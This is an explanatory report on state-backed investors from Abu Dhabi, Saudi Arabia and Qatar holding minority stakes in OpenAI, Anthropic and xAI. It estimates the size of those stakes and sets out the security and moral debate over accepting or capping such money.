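# Gulf sovereign capital in frontier AI developers and its security scrutiny

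## The Gulf investors and what they own

State-backed investors from Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and Qatar own minority stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These American companies are called frontier developers because they train the most capable general AI models. The Gulf investors began buying in 2024. xAI merged into Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed on the stock market that June. Anthropic listed in November, and OpenAI remains private. The stakes are worth large sums, though each is a small percentage of the company. People in Washington and in the AI companies disagree about whether the stakes are a security risk, a source of money that is acceptable within limits, or a useful way of tying the Gulf to the United States.

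### Why the developers need outside capital

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called model weights. To set these numbers, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. This is very expensive, so developers need a lot of money. Governments care who has access to the finished weights because they are cheap to copy, and anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid to train it.

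Anthropic spent more on computing and infrastructure than it earned in revenue in each year from 2023 to 2025. According to SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a guide to the company's listing documents, this spending was $433 million in 2023, $2.52 billion in 2024 and $7.33 billion in 2025, against revenue of $41 million, $386 million and $4.58 billion. The company's long-term commitments suggest that it will still need outside money, even though revenue rose to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and the operating loss narrowed to $1.26 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030.

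Few institutions can invest on this scale, and several of them are in the Gulf. A sovereign investor is a fund or company that invests money owned or directed by a state. The sovereign funds of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) together control more than $4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска*. Their governments want their economies to depend less on oil. Saudi Arabia has set a target for AI to contribute 12% of GDP by the end of the decade, and the UAE has set one of 40% by 2031, as Hancock (2026) reported in *The Gulf states are betting big on AI*. Hancock also notes that Saudi Arabia's main fund and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala both put large sums into SoftBank's $93 billion Vision Fund in 2017. The Vision Fund invested in WeWork, an office-rental company that later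 filed for bankruptcy.

Foreign investments in sensitive American businesses may need clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body led by the Treasury that reviews foreign investments for national security risk. CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate conditions with the parties, or refer it to the president, who can block the deal or order the investor to sell. It looks first at whether a foreigner gains control. It may also review a smaller stake, known as a covered investment, if the stake, unlike a passive one, brings certain kinds of access, a board seat, or a say in decisions at a sensitive company.

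### The investors

MGX is the most active of the Gulf investors and the hardest to classify. Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which the UAE's president had set up seven weeks earlier, announced the company on March 11, 2024. The UAE Embassy's official notice, *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), names two founding partners, Mubadala, which is one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and cloud-computing company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) traces the idea for MGX to 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared.

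MGX manages outside investors' money and calls itself a private investment firm, but it still meets the "directed by a state" part of the definition of a sovereign investor. Its chairman is a senior state official, its founding partners include a sovereign fund, and Abu Dhabi created it to carry out a government strategy. In July 2026 it closed its first fund with $49 billion, $4 billion above target. The money came from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026). NDTV says this outside capital separates MGX from the traditional Gulf funds, which mostly invest government money. The outside investors have a claim on part of what MGX earns but do not appear to direct it. MGX aims to manage more than $100 billion by investing about $10 billion a year.

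MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. WAM, the UAE's state news agency, reports in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026) that he presided in February as directors discussed the firm's purchases of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI shares. The government's security adviser thus heads the board that reviews its largest AI investments. He also chairs G42, an AI company that might have commercial uses for what the three developers know.

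The rest of the board ties MGX to its two founders, Mubadala and G42. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, is vice-chairman, and Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, is a director. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, MGX's own chief executive, came from Mubadala's direct-investment business. According to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX talks AI investment strategy, deal access*, the firm sees no conflict in backing three rivals. Its investment chief regards OpenAI as having the advantage with consumers, Anthropic as the company for business and xAI as the winner in robotics. MGX also invests in AI infrastructure, including Stargate, the American data-centre venture it announced with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025.

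Saudi Arabia works through the Public Investment Fund (PIF), its main sovereign wealth fund, and Humain, an AI company that PIF launched in May 2025. Humain is as much an operating business as an investor, and develops data centres, an Arabic language model called Allam and a line of computers. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that Humain is preparing a stock market listing, with no date or size announced. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is a more conventional investor, a national wealth fund that takes minority positions in many companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reports that QIA had $524 billion when it first appeared among Anthropic's shareholders.

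### The stakes

The table lists the known purchases as of early December 2026. A lettered series is a round of private fundraising, and later letters mean later rounds. "Valuation" is the value investors put on the whole company in that round, including the new money.

| Developer | Investor | Round | Round size | Valuation | Investor's own amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | October 2024 | $6.6bn | $157bn | Undisclosed |
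| OpenAI | MGX | 2025 | $40bn | $300bn | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | MGX | Employee share sale, on MGX's board agenda in February 2026 | WAM gives none | WAM gives none | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | MGX (co-lead) | March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | ATIC Third, linked to Mubadala | Sale by the FTX estate, 2024 | $884m | About $18bn | Nearly $500m |
| Anthropic | QIA | Series F, September 2025 | $13bn | $183bn | Undisclosed |
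| Anthropic | MGX (co-lead) and QIA | Series G, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | Undisclosed; MGX reportedly in talks for "hundreds of millions" |
| Anthropic | MGX | Series H, May 2026 | $65bn | $965bn | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | MGX | Stock market listing, November 2026 | $81.3bn | About $1.5tn | Undisclosed |
| xAI | QIA | Series C, December 2024 | $6bn | Not announced | Undisclosed |
| xAI, now SpaceX | MGX and QIA | Series E, January 2026 | $20bn | $250bn for xAI in the February merger | Undisclosed |
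| xAI, now SpaceX | Humain | Series E | $20bn | As above | $3bn, about 0.24% of the merged company |

MGX's history with OpenAI is the longest. It joined the $6.6 billion round of 2024, as Trends MENA reported at the time. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s board meeting* (2025) recorded "an additional major investment" at the $300 billion valuation. WAM counted the purchase from employees as the fourth follow-on investment, and Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, counts the $122 billion round as the fifth. Including the first, that makes six purchases, of which the table can identify only four. MGX's share of OpenAI can't be reliably estimated because no amount has been published for any of them.

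Anthropic's announcements identify investors in its rounds but do not give the amount each invested. The Series G release, reprinted in UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026), lists MGX as a co-lead and includes QIA in a longer list of significant investors. Three months later, Anthropic (2026) included MGX in the equivalent list for Series H, below the leads and co-leads, and did not name QIA. QIA may still have invested, since such lists cover only the larger participants, but there is no evidence that it did.

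Humain has been more open about its holding than the other Gulf investors. It announced that it had invested $3 billion in xAI's last round before the merger, making it "a significant minority shareholder", and that its holding had since been converted into SpaceX shares. EnterpriseAM's *MGX is in on Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX's takeover valued xAI at $250 billion, so $3 billion was equal to about 1.2% of xAI. Because xAI made up one fifth of the merged company, which was valued at $1.25 trillion, Humain's share of the whole was about 0.24%. This matches the Bloomberg estimate cited by ServerNews. The calculation assumes that Humain's xAI shares were worth what it paid for them, so the true figure may be slightly higher.

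SpaceX's listing diluted Humain's holding slightly, to roughly 0.23%, but made it more valuable. Trading began at a market value of $1.78 trillion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street's Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026), which would put Humain's shares at about $4 billion if it sold none. Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company built by the private investor Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, and his private office disclosed a joint 0.63% of SpaceX before the listing, more than twice Humain's stake. Some Gulf money is private, so a count of "Gulf stakes" that includes it will overstate what governments hold.

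The only other purchase with a known price is also the earliest Gulf purchase of Anthropic shares. The collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had been an early shareholder, and in 2024 its bankruptcy estate sold most of its shares. Court papers covered in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* show that the largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which has links to Mubadala and bought about 16 million shares for nearly $500 million. Those shares matter in working out how much of Anthropic MGX owns.

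### Estimating MGX's share of Anthropic

MGX has disclosed its gain on Anthropic but not the size of its stake. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg News that the stake had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at $97.17 a share, the closing price on November 19, the first day of trading. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the same figure. The gain, the share price and Anthropic's share count are enough to set limits on the size of the stake.

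Anthropic's valuation depends on which of two share counts is used. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) gives about 13.20 billion shares outstanding after the listing, plus 1.77 billion employee options, 1.07 billion shares promised to staff and 2.05 billion reserved for future grants. If all of those became stock, there would be 18.09 billion shares, which is the fully diluted count. At the closing price of $97.17, the company is worth $1.28 trillion on the first count and $1.76 trillion on the second. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s US$1.5 trillion debut rewrites venture capital’s playbook* gives $1.3 trillion and $1.8 trillion for the same close, which is consistent with both counts.

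MGX must own more than 1.1% of the fully diluted shares. If it had paid nothing, its $20 billion gain would be the full value of its stake, which at $97.17 a share is about 206 million shares, or 1.1% of the total. MGX did pay something, so its stake is worth more than its gain.

The stake MGX would need for a $20 billion gain depends on when it bought. Company valuations give a rough estimate. If MGX had bought everything at the Series G valuation of $380 billion, each 1% of the company would have gained 1% of the difference between $1.76 trillion and $380 billion, or $13.8 billion, so MGX would need a stake of about 1.5%. If it had bought everything at the Series H valuation of $965 billion, each 1% would have gained only $7.9 billion, and it would need about 2.5%.

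This shortcut has a flaw. It assumes that an investor who bought 1% still has 1%, and Anthropic kept issuing shares. The Series G and Series H valuations imply about 14.7 billion and 16.4 billion shares, against 18.1 billion now, so 1% bought in February has shrunk to about 0.8% and 1% bought in May to about 0.9%. Prices per share avoid the problem. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) lists them, adjusted for the ten-for-one share split of September 2026. The calculation is then the gain divided by the difference between $97.17 and the price paid:

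| If MGX had bought everything at | Price paid | Shares needed for a $20bn gain | Share of fully diluted total | Cost to MGX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FTX sale, 2024 | About $3 | 212m | 1.2% | $0.6bn |
| Series F, September 2025 | $14.10 | 241m | 1.3% | $3.4bn |
| Series G, February 2026 | $25.91 | 281m | 1.6% | $7.3bn |
| Series H, May 2026 | $58.90 | 523m | 2.9% | $30.8bn |
| The listing, November 2026 | $83.00 | 1,411m | 7.8% | $117bn |

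(The FTX price comes from Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*, an account of a Dubai property developer who paid $50 million for 1.67 million shares in the same sale, or about $30 each before the split.)

The last row is impossible because Anthropic and its founders sold only 980 million shares in the listing. The Series H row is nearly impossible because MGX would have had to supply almost half of a $65 billion round in which Anthropic listed it below ten leads and co-leads. That investment would also have made MGX a bigger holder than Lightspeed Venture Partners, which The Business Times identifies as Anthropic's largest financial investor, with just over 2%.

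Even the Series G row requires an implausibly large investment in that round. Just before it closed, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported talks over "hundreds of millions of dollars". The final amount may have been larger, but even $1 billion would have bought 39 million shares and gained $2.75 billion by November 19, leaving about $17 billion of profit unexplained. To earn the remainder on Series H shares alone, MGX would have had to spend about $26 billion on them. So most of the gain very probably comes from cheap shares acquired before Series G. WAM calls the Series G purchase a follow-on, which means that MGX already held shares, and Varghese also reports that it did.

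Public sources don't settle where that earlier position came from. UAE Perspectives writes that MGX's investment "builds on" Mubadala's 2024 purchase, which could mean that MGX took over the FTX shares or only that Abu Dhabi had invested before. The first reading is consistent with MGX's reported profit. After the split, the FTX block amounts to about 160 million shares, which had gained roughly $15 billion by the November 19 close, three quarters of that profit. Adding $1 billion at Series G and about $3.4 billion at Series H brings the total gain to $20 billion, on some 256 million shares, or 1.4% of the company. If MGX does not own the FTX block and instead made its early purchases at the Series F price, it would have needed about 181 million shares to gain the same $15 billion, for a total of some 277 million shares, or 1.5%. The two estimates are close because most of the value of any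 share bought that early is profit.

The main uncertainty in the estimate of MGX's stake is how many shares it bought in the listing. Each $1 billion spent at $83 a share bought 12 million shares, about 0.07% of the company. Those shares had risen only $14.17 each by the close, for a gain of $171 million. A purchase of several billion dollars would therefore raise the stake by a few tenths of a percentage point but barely change the reported gain. Lightspeed's position still implies a ceiling of about 2% on MGX's stake.

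MGX probably owns between 1.2% and 1.7% of Anthropic on the fully diluted count, which is about 1.6% to 2.3% of shares outstanding. The fully diluted figure could be as high as 2% if MGX bought heavily in November. News reports do not always say which count they use. MGX's stake is similar in size to that of a large venture capital firm such as Menlo Ventures, which has nearly 1.5%. Amazon and Google together have about 28.4%. These percentages are shares of Anthropic's value, not of its votes, which the company's founders and a special trust largely control.

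The dollar value of MGX's holding is less stable than its percentage stake. Anthropic's stock fell 9% on its second day of trading, which cut MGX's gain by around $2 billion. The holding may also shrink. In October, Sheikh Tahnoon's board discussed selling some of MGX's existing investments to return cash early to its fund's investors, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026).

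## The case for refusing or capping Gulf money

Critics of the Gulf stakes care more about who owns them than about their size. Their security argument is that a state shareholder may gain information, leverage or goodwill, and use it against American interests through its own intelligence services or by passing it to a third country, usually China. Their moral and political argument is that AI profits and access should not strengthen authoritarian governments. A person can accept either argument and reject the other. A Gulf shareholder with no access or influence would raise no security worry, but its profits would still go to a ruling family. An investor from a democracy with close business ties to China would raise the security worry without the moral one.

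### The security argument

The full argument has five steps:

1. The investor answers to a government whose interests differ from those of the United States.
2. Owning shares gives that government information, leverage or goodwill that it could not get as a customer.
3. The government would use these against American interests, or let China do so.
4. Contracts and government reviews cannot reliably prevent this.
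5. The remaining risk is worse than doing without the money.

Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims, and step 5 is a judgement about how much risk to accept.

MGX clearly answers to a foreign government, because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the UAE's national security adviser. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, stressed the sheikh's double role as official and businessman in a letter to a federal prosecutor (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The letter concerned World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, in which a firm tied to the sheikh reportedly bought a large stake, but the point applies equally to MGX. Elly Rostoum, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, sees the issue as "who governs the private firms that mediate military capability" and argues that ownership matters more now that armed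 forces use frontier models for intelligence analysis and targeting, as in the Iran war.

It is harder to establish how much a shareholder learns, and the most detailed warnings concern the purchase of a whole company. In September 2025 PIF and two American investment firms agreed to buy the video game company Electronic Arts for $55 billion. Democratic senators Richard Blumenthal and Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter that Saudi Arabia might gain access to the company's AI research as well as its users' data (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Warren Sound Alarm on Acquisition of American Video Game Producer*). Lawfare's *The CFIUS Review That Will Never Be*, which analyzes the same deal, adds that a buyer acquires the employees' know-how, and that export rules are unlikely to stop such knowledge from moving around inside a company.

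These warnings apply only partly to the AI developers. PIF was expected to own most of Electronic Arts and take it private, which would end the company's duty to report regularly to American regulators. A shareholder with 1% or 2% doesn't have a majority owner's power over staff or research. Anthropic and SpaceX have instead moved from private companies to public ones, which must disclose more. OpenAI is somewhat more comparable because it is still private, though MGX is one of its many investors.

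An investor without votes can still have leverage, because a developer that expects to need more money has a reason to please a large backer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a memo to staff that this gives investors "some soft power", according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*. Anthropic's listing has probably weakened that leverage, since the company can now raise money from the public.

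Governments can bargain with promises of investment too. Rostoum counts $5.3 trillion in pledges to the United States from foreign government investors since 2025, including $3.2 trillion from the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, but warns that some pledges may never materialise. When President Trump announced sales of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in May 2025, eight Senate Democrats (2025) wrote that he was trading away sensitive technology for "illusory promises of foreign investment".

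Goodwill in Washington is the hardest of these gains to measure. In July 2026 the Commerce Department said it would move the UAE into the export category reserved for America's most trusted partners. Two senior House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, then demanded answers about the World Liberty purchase in a letter announced by the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove (2026). The decision came after the payment, which is suggestive but doesn't prove that the payment caused it. The payment is also weak evidence about stakes in AI developers, because it went to a company owned by the president's family. A stake in a developer would have to win goodwill differently, for example by giving an influential American company a reason to lobby for its shareholder's country.

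Critics nearly always mean China when they refer to a third country. Raja Krishnamoorthi, Khanna's predecessor on the committee, warned in May 2025 that chips sold to the Gulf could end up in Chinese hands, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025). When the administration authorised exports that November, he described the buyers as firms "with deep ties to Beijing" in *Krishnamoorthi* (2025), a statement published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. The eight senators gave reasons to suspect the governments as well as the firms, writing that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with the Chinese technology company Huawei, held joint exercises with the Chinese military and built relationships with its universities.

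The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, shares the worry about China but draws a milder conclusion. In July 2024 he and Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, requested a classified briefing on Microsoft's partnership with G42. They feared that American technology could reach China without "robust protections", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024). A year later Moolenaar asked for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" on the Trump administration's Gulf deals, as quoted in The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*. In a letter to the commerce secretary, published by the House Select Committee on China, he praised the UAE agreement as a way to reinforce American dominance if it came with such guardrails. He disagrees with step 4 of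 the case for refusal because he thinks safeguards can work.

Most of these statements are about chips, which carry different risks from shares. A Chinese user might directly access the computing power of chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre. A share is a claim on a company's value, plus whatever rights come with it. The evidence on chips is relevant to step 3 because it bears on what Gulf governments and companies might do with American technology. But the security case against the stakes depends on step 2, whether a small shareholder obtains anything worth passing on, and the evidence on chips has little bearing on that.

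### The moral and political argument

Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, applied the moral argument to Anthropic in June 2026. The company had just published a policy paper in which it wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment" and described how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack governments. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) pointed out that the paper did not mention Anthropic's shareholder in Abu Dhabi, which he called "a repressive and authoritarian monarchy". The UAE does not allow political parties and punishes criticism of its rulers. Biddle accepts that the stake is probably small, but thinks taking the money at all shows a double standard.

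A double standard alone does not show that Anthropic should refuse the money, because Anthropic could instead stop presenting itself as a defence against authoritarianism. It might also deny the inconsistency, since democracies could lead in AI even if a monarchy owned 1.5% of a leading company and had no access to its models. To make the case for refusal, critics need evidence that the governments commit serious abuses, that a stake brings them money, access or prestige, and that these benefits help them to keep power or continue the abuses. They also need the moral premise that a company should not knowingly contribute to this.

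Critics support the premise about abuses with several cases. Biddle cites ToTok, a messaging app once popular in the UAE. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials, citing a classified intelligence assessment, believed the Emirati government was using the app to track users' conversations and movements. Senate Banking Democrats write in *American National Security for Sale* that Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42 and an MGX director, previously ran an app that American intelligence agencies had identified as an Emirati spying tool. ToTok's makers denied it was a spying tool, and the UAE's telecoms regulator said that Emirati law prohibits unlawful interception. If the American assessment is right, the case also supports the security argument, because it would link an MGX director to a past intelligence operation.

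The main Saudi example is the 2018 killing of Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist and critic of the government, in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF and, according to Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2024), has "unchecked control" of the fund. The organisation found that the Saudi agents who killed Khashoggi flew to Istanbul on two planes owned by Sky Prime Aviation. That company had passed to PIF during the crown prince's 2017 "anti-corruption" crackdown, in which the authorities arbitrarily detained members of the Saudi elite and took their property. American intelligence agencies concluded in an assessment released in 2021 that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. The Saudi government rejected the assessment. The crown prince denies ordering the killing but has said that he bears responsibility as the country's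 leader.

PIF is connected to frontier AI through Humain and its SpaceX shares. Human Rights Watch published its findings before Humain existed and did not discuss AI, but its argument can still be applied to Humain because it concerns who controls the fund's money.

The gravest allegation against the UAE concerns Sudan. Members of Congress have cited evidence that the UAE arms the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army in a war that has killed more than 150,000 people, according to Senate Banking Democrats. The administration approved a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE in May 2025 over these objections. In June 2026, five senior Senate Banking Democrats (2026) and colleagues from other committees raised the sale again when they requested hearings on Emirati investments. The UAE denies arming the group. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice, which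 dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts. The allegation does not involve MGX, although the UAE's national security adviser chairs the firm.

None of these cases involves Qatar, so they give no direct reason to refuse QIA's money. Critics who want to keep QIA out would need either evidence about Qatar's own conduct or an argument that no undemocratic government should profit from frontier AI.

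Financial gain is the weakest reason to think the stakes strengthen these governments. MGX's $20 billion gain on Anthropic is about 0.5% of the more than $4 trillion held by the four Gulf states' sovereign funds. Humain's SpaceX shares were worth about $4 billion at the listing, or 0.4% of the $925 billion at which Human Rights Watch's *The Man Who Bought The World* values PIF. Sums of this size will not decide whether a ruling family stays in power. Prestige may matter more. Human Rights Watch argues that PIF's investments in golf and football help distract attention from Saudi abuses, and even a very small stake in a famous AI company could do the same.

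### What kind of limit?

The simplest limit is to refuse all Gulf money, and Anthropic once came close to doing so. The company first ruled out money from the region on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* gives a narrower account, in which Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 because of national security. That account fits better with the FTX estate's sale of Anthropic shares to a Mubadala-linked buyer that year, although Anthropic was not the seller.

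If Tangermann is right, Anthropic's policy barred one state. Human Rights Watch proposes something similar for PIF. It wants companies to investigate human rights risks before dealing with the fund, and to suspend dealings if serious harm is unavoidable. For SpaceX, that could mean ending its relationship with Humain. It is difficult to choose a test for which states to bar. Khashoggi's killing counts most heavily against Saudi Arabia, while G42's reported links to China count against the UAE, so a developer that cares about both issues would have to exclude both states.

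A percentage cap would allow every investor in up to a fixed share. Neither Blumenthal and Warren's letter nor the eight senators' letter proposes a number. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, does specify a percentage, but it applies to all shareholders. It would give the American government half the equity in large AI companies, which would roughly halve everyone else's share, including MGX's. Under existing rules, a percentage threshold triggers a review but does not limit ownership. According to Lawfare, companies must notify CFIUS when a foreign government acquires at least 25% of the votes in a business that develops critical technology.

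A cap would have to be very low to affect MGX's position in Anthropic. If MGX owns 1.2% to 1.7% of the company, a 5% cap would change nothing, and a 1% cap would force it to sell between a sixth and two fifths of its holding. That would reduce its profits, but it might not reduce its access to information, because a contract can give a small shareholder generous information rights.

A bar on governance rights directly limits the investor's access and influence by keeping its stake passive. Lawfare describes several ways CFIUS can do this, such as firewalls around sensitive information or an independent trustee who represents the investor in the company's governance. Blumenthal and Warren asked CFIUS to consider imposing such conditions on the Electronic Arts deal or blocking it. Such limits should satisfy people who worry about security and trust the safeguards, but they don't address the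 moral objection, since the foreign government still gets the profits and prestige.

Stock market listings have also made Gulf money harder to refuse. A private company can usually choose its investors, so OpenAI can still turn MGX away. Anthropic and SpaceX can exclude a Gulf fund from private share sales, but they cannot easily stop it from buying shares on the market. Banning or capping those purchases would require a government rule or an ownership limit in the company's charter.

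### Would refusal achieve anything?

One reply to the critics is that money from other autocracies reaches these companies anyway. Private equity firms do not have to disclose their investors, as Rostoum points out, and money can pass through several funds before it reaches an American company. Senators Warren and Kim (2026) asked the Pentagon about reports that Chinese investors had bought SpaceX shares through companies in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands. A SpaceX investor had reportedly testified that he had routed Chinese money through the Caribbean several times. SpaceX had earlier cancelled a $50 million investment from the Chinese-owned LEO Group after the deal became public. The senators wrote that there was no public information on the size of Chinese investors' stake in SpaceX, and they asked the Pentagon for the percentage.

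This shows that refusing MGX would not keep all authoritarian money out, but it does not show that MGX's money is harmless. Warren and Kim themselves concluded that the Pentagon should identify the hidden investors and review the risks. The reply does expose a weakness in a limit that covers only named state funds, because a government could invest through intermediaries instead, where its money would be harder to monitor. Even a named investor can bring in money from elsewhere. MGX's $49 billion fund, for example, includes outside investors from Asia. A workable cap would therefore have to require disclosure of the people and governments behind each fund.

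Another reply is that refusal leaves the capital to rivals. Tangermann reports that Amodei argued in his memo that it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without Gulf money. If Anthropic had refused, MGX could have put more into OpenAI or xAI, and Abu Dhabi would still have profited from frontier AI. A refusal that only moves the money to a competitor does little to weaken authoritarian governments. But this reply does not answer the principle that a company should not itself contribute to abuse, whatever its rivals do.

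A rule covering every American developer would remove the domestic version of this problem, though Gulf funds could still invest in developers abroad or in their own companies. Refusing alone would probably also have hurt Anthropic less than Amodei feared, given the sums involved. In the scenario that best fits its reported gain, MGX supplied about $4.4 billion of the $95 billion Anthropic raised in its Series G and Series H rounds, or less than 5%. The same amount would have added under 4% to OpenAI's $122 billion round.

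## Why developers accept the money or limit it

Abu Dhabi probably supplied less than 5% of the money in Anthropic's two largest private rounds. But Anthropic decided to seek Gulf investment in July 2025, when it was far smaller. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in a leaked memo to staff that he thought the company would otherwise struggle to keep up with richer rivals. He was willing to have Gulf states as shareholders but not to build data centres on their territory, while OpenAI has accepted both.

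### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

Anthropic first had to choose among Gulf investors in early 2024, when FTX's bankruptcy estate put its roughly 8% stake in the company up for sale to repay FTX's customers. FTX had invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing. According to Kantrowitz's *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei had liked the interest that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, took in AI safety, but saw enough warning signs to keep him off the board and give him nonvoting shares. The shares still carried no votes when the estate offered them, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* notes.

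Anthropic's founders had some control over who could buy FTX's stake in the company, though Anthropic did not run the sale. PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* reports that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, stayed out of the discussions but had the right to challenge potential investors. They told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia. The Block, citing a CNBC report based on anonymous sources, says the executives' reason was national security. CryptoSlate also cites Saudi Arabia's relations with China and its human rights record, including the killing of Jamal Khashoggi, though this may be the outlet's own interpretation.

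Anthropic's founders did not keep Abu Dhabi from buying a stake. ATIC Third International, a company linked to Mubadala, bought $500 million of the shares, or 57% of the $880 million that about two dozen buyers paid in total, according to Data Center Dynamics. At Anthropic's valuation of $18.4 billion, that was about 2.7% of the company, probably a larger share than MGX holds today.

Financial need can't explain why the founders let this purchase go ahead, because all the money went to FTX's creditors. They most likely treated the two states differently because they thought Saudi Arabia was the greater risk. The shares' lack of votes doesn't explain the difference, since a Saudi buyer would have received the same shares. If the founders were worried about national security, it is unclear why they saw Saudi Arabia as riskier, because critics in Washington have accused both countries of working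 closely with China.

### Amodei's memo

In May 2024, two months after the FTX sale, an interviewer asked Amodei where Anthropic would find the money for later generations of models. The company had raised around $7 billion, and some competitors had far more. Amodei mentioned traditional investors, large computing providers and "miscellaneous other sources that we may not have thought of", according to TIME's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog*. When the interviewer suggested government funding, Amodei said he was interested in democratic governments leading the technology.

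Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion by July 2025, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google, but was still unprofitable. That month WIRED obtained a message in which its CEO, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that he conceded this would "enrich dictators".

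This was a smaller reversal than some outlets suggested, because Anthropic had already accepted an Abu Dhabi shareholder when a third party was selling. The difference was that Anthropic would now seek money from Gulf governments to fund its own growth. The two countries in the memo did not include Saudi Arabia, which Anthropic had previously turned away.

Amodei began with the amount of capital available in the Middle East, which he put at "easily $100B or more", five times everything Anthropic had raised since its founding. The company could not have taken anything close to that sum and remained independent. Investors had valued it at $61.5 billion earlier that year, and at that price $100 billion of new money would have bought more than 60% of the company. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of what Anthropic and its competitors could raise there over several years.

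He then argued that it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without this money. Kantrowitz calls him perhaps the purest believer among AI research leaders in the "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably as developers increase computing power, data and model size. On this view, a developer with much less money will eventually have worse models, however good its researchers are. Yet Amodei had also told investors that Anthropic could build cutting-edge models at a tenth of the usual cost, which would reduce its need for Gulf money.

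Anthropic also had a reason besides profit to stay at the frontier. According to Kantrowitz, its early plan was to build leading models and use safe practices that would pressure other developers to do the same. A company that falls behind has less of this influence. Keeping that influence can justify taking Gulf money despite the harm, but only to someone who believes that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer rather than mostly speeding up a dangerous race.

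Amodei called the harm "a real downside" but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business. Almost no large company could follow that rule, since bad people are among its customers and can buy its shares. But the critics' principle is less demanding: a company should not knowingly choose an abusive government as an investor. Companies can usually avoid doing that.

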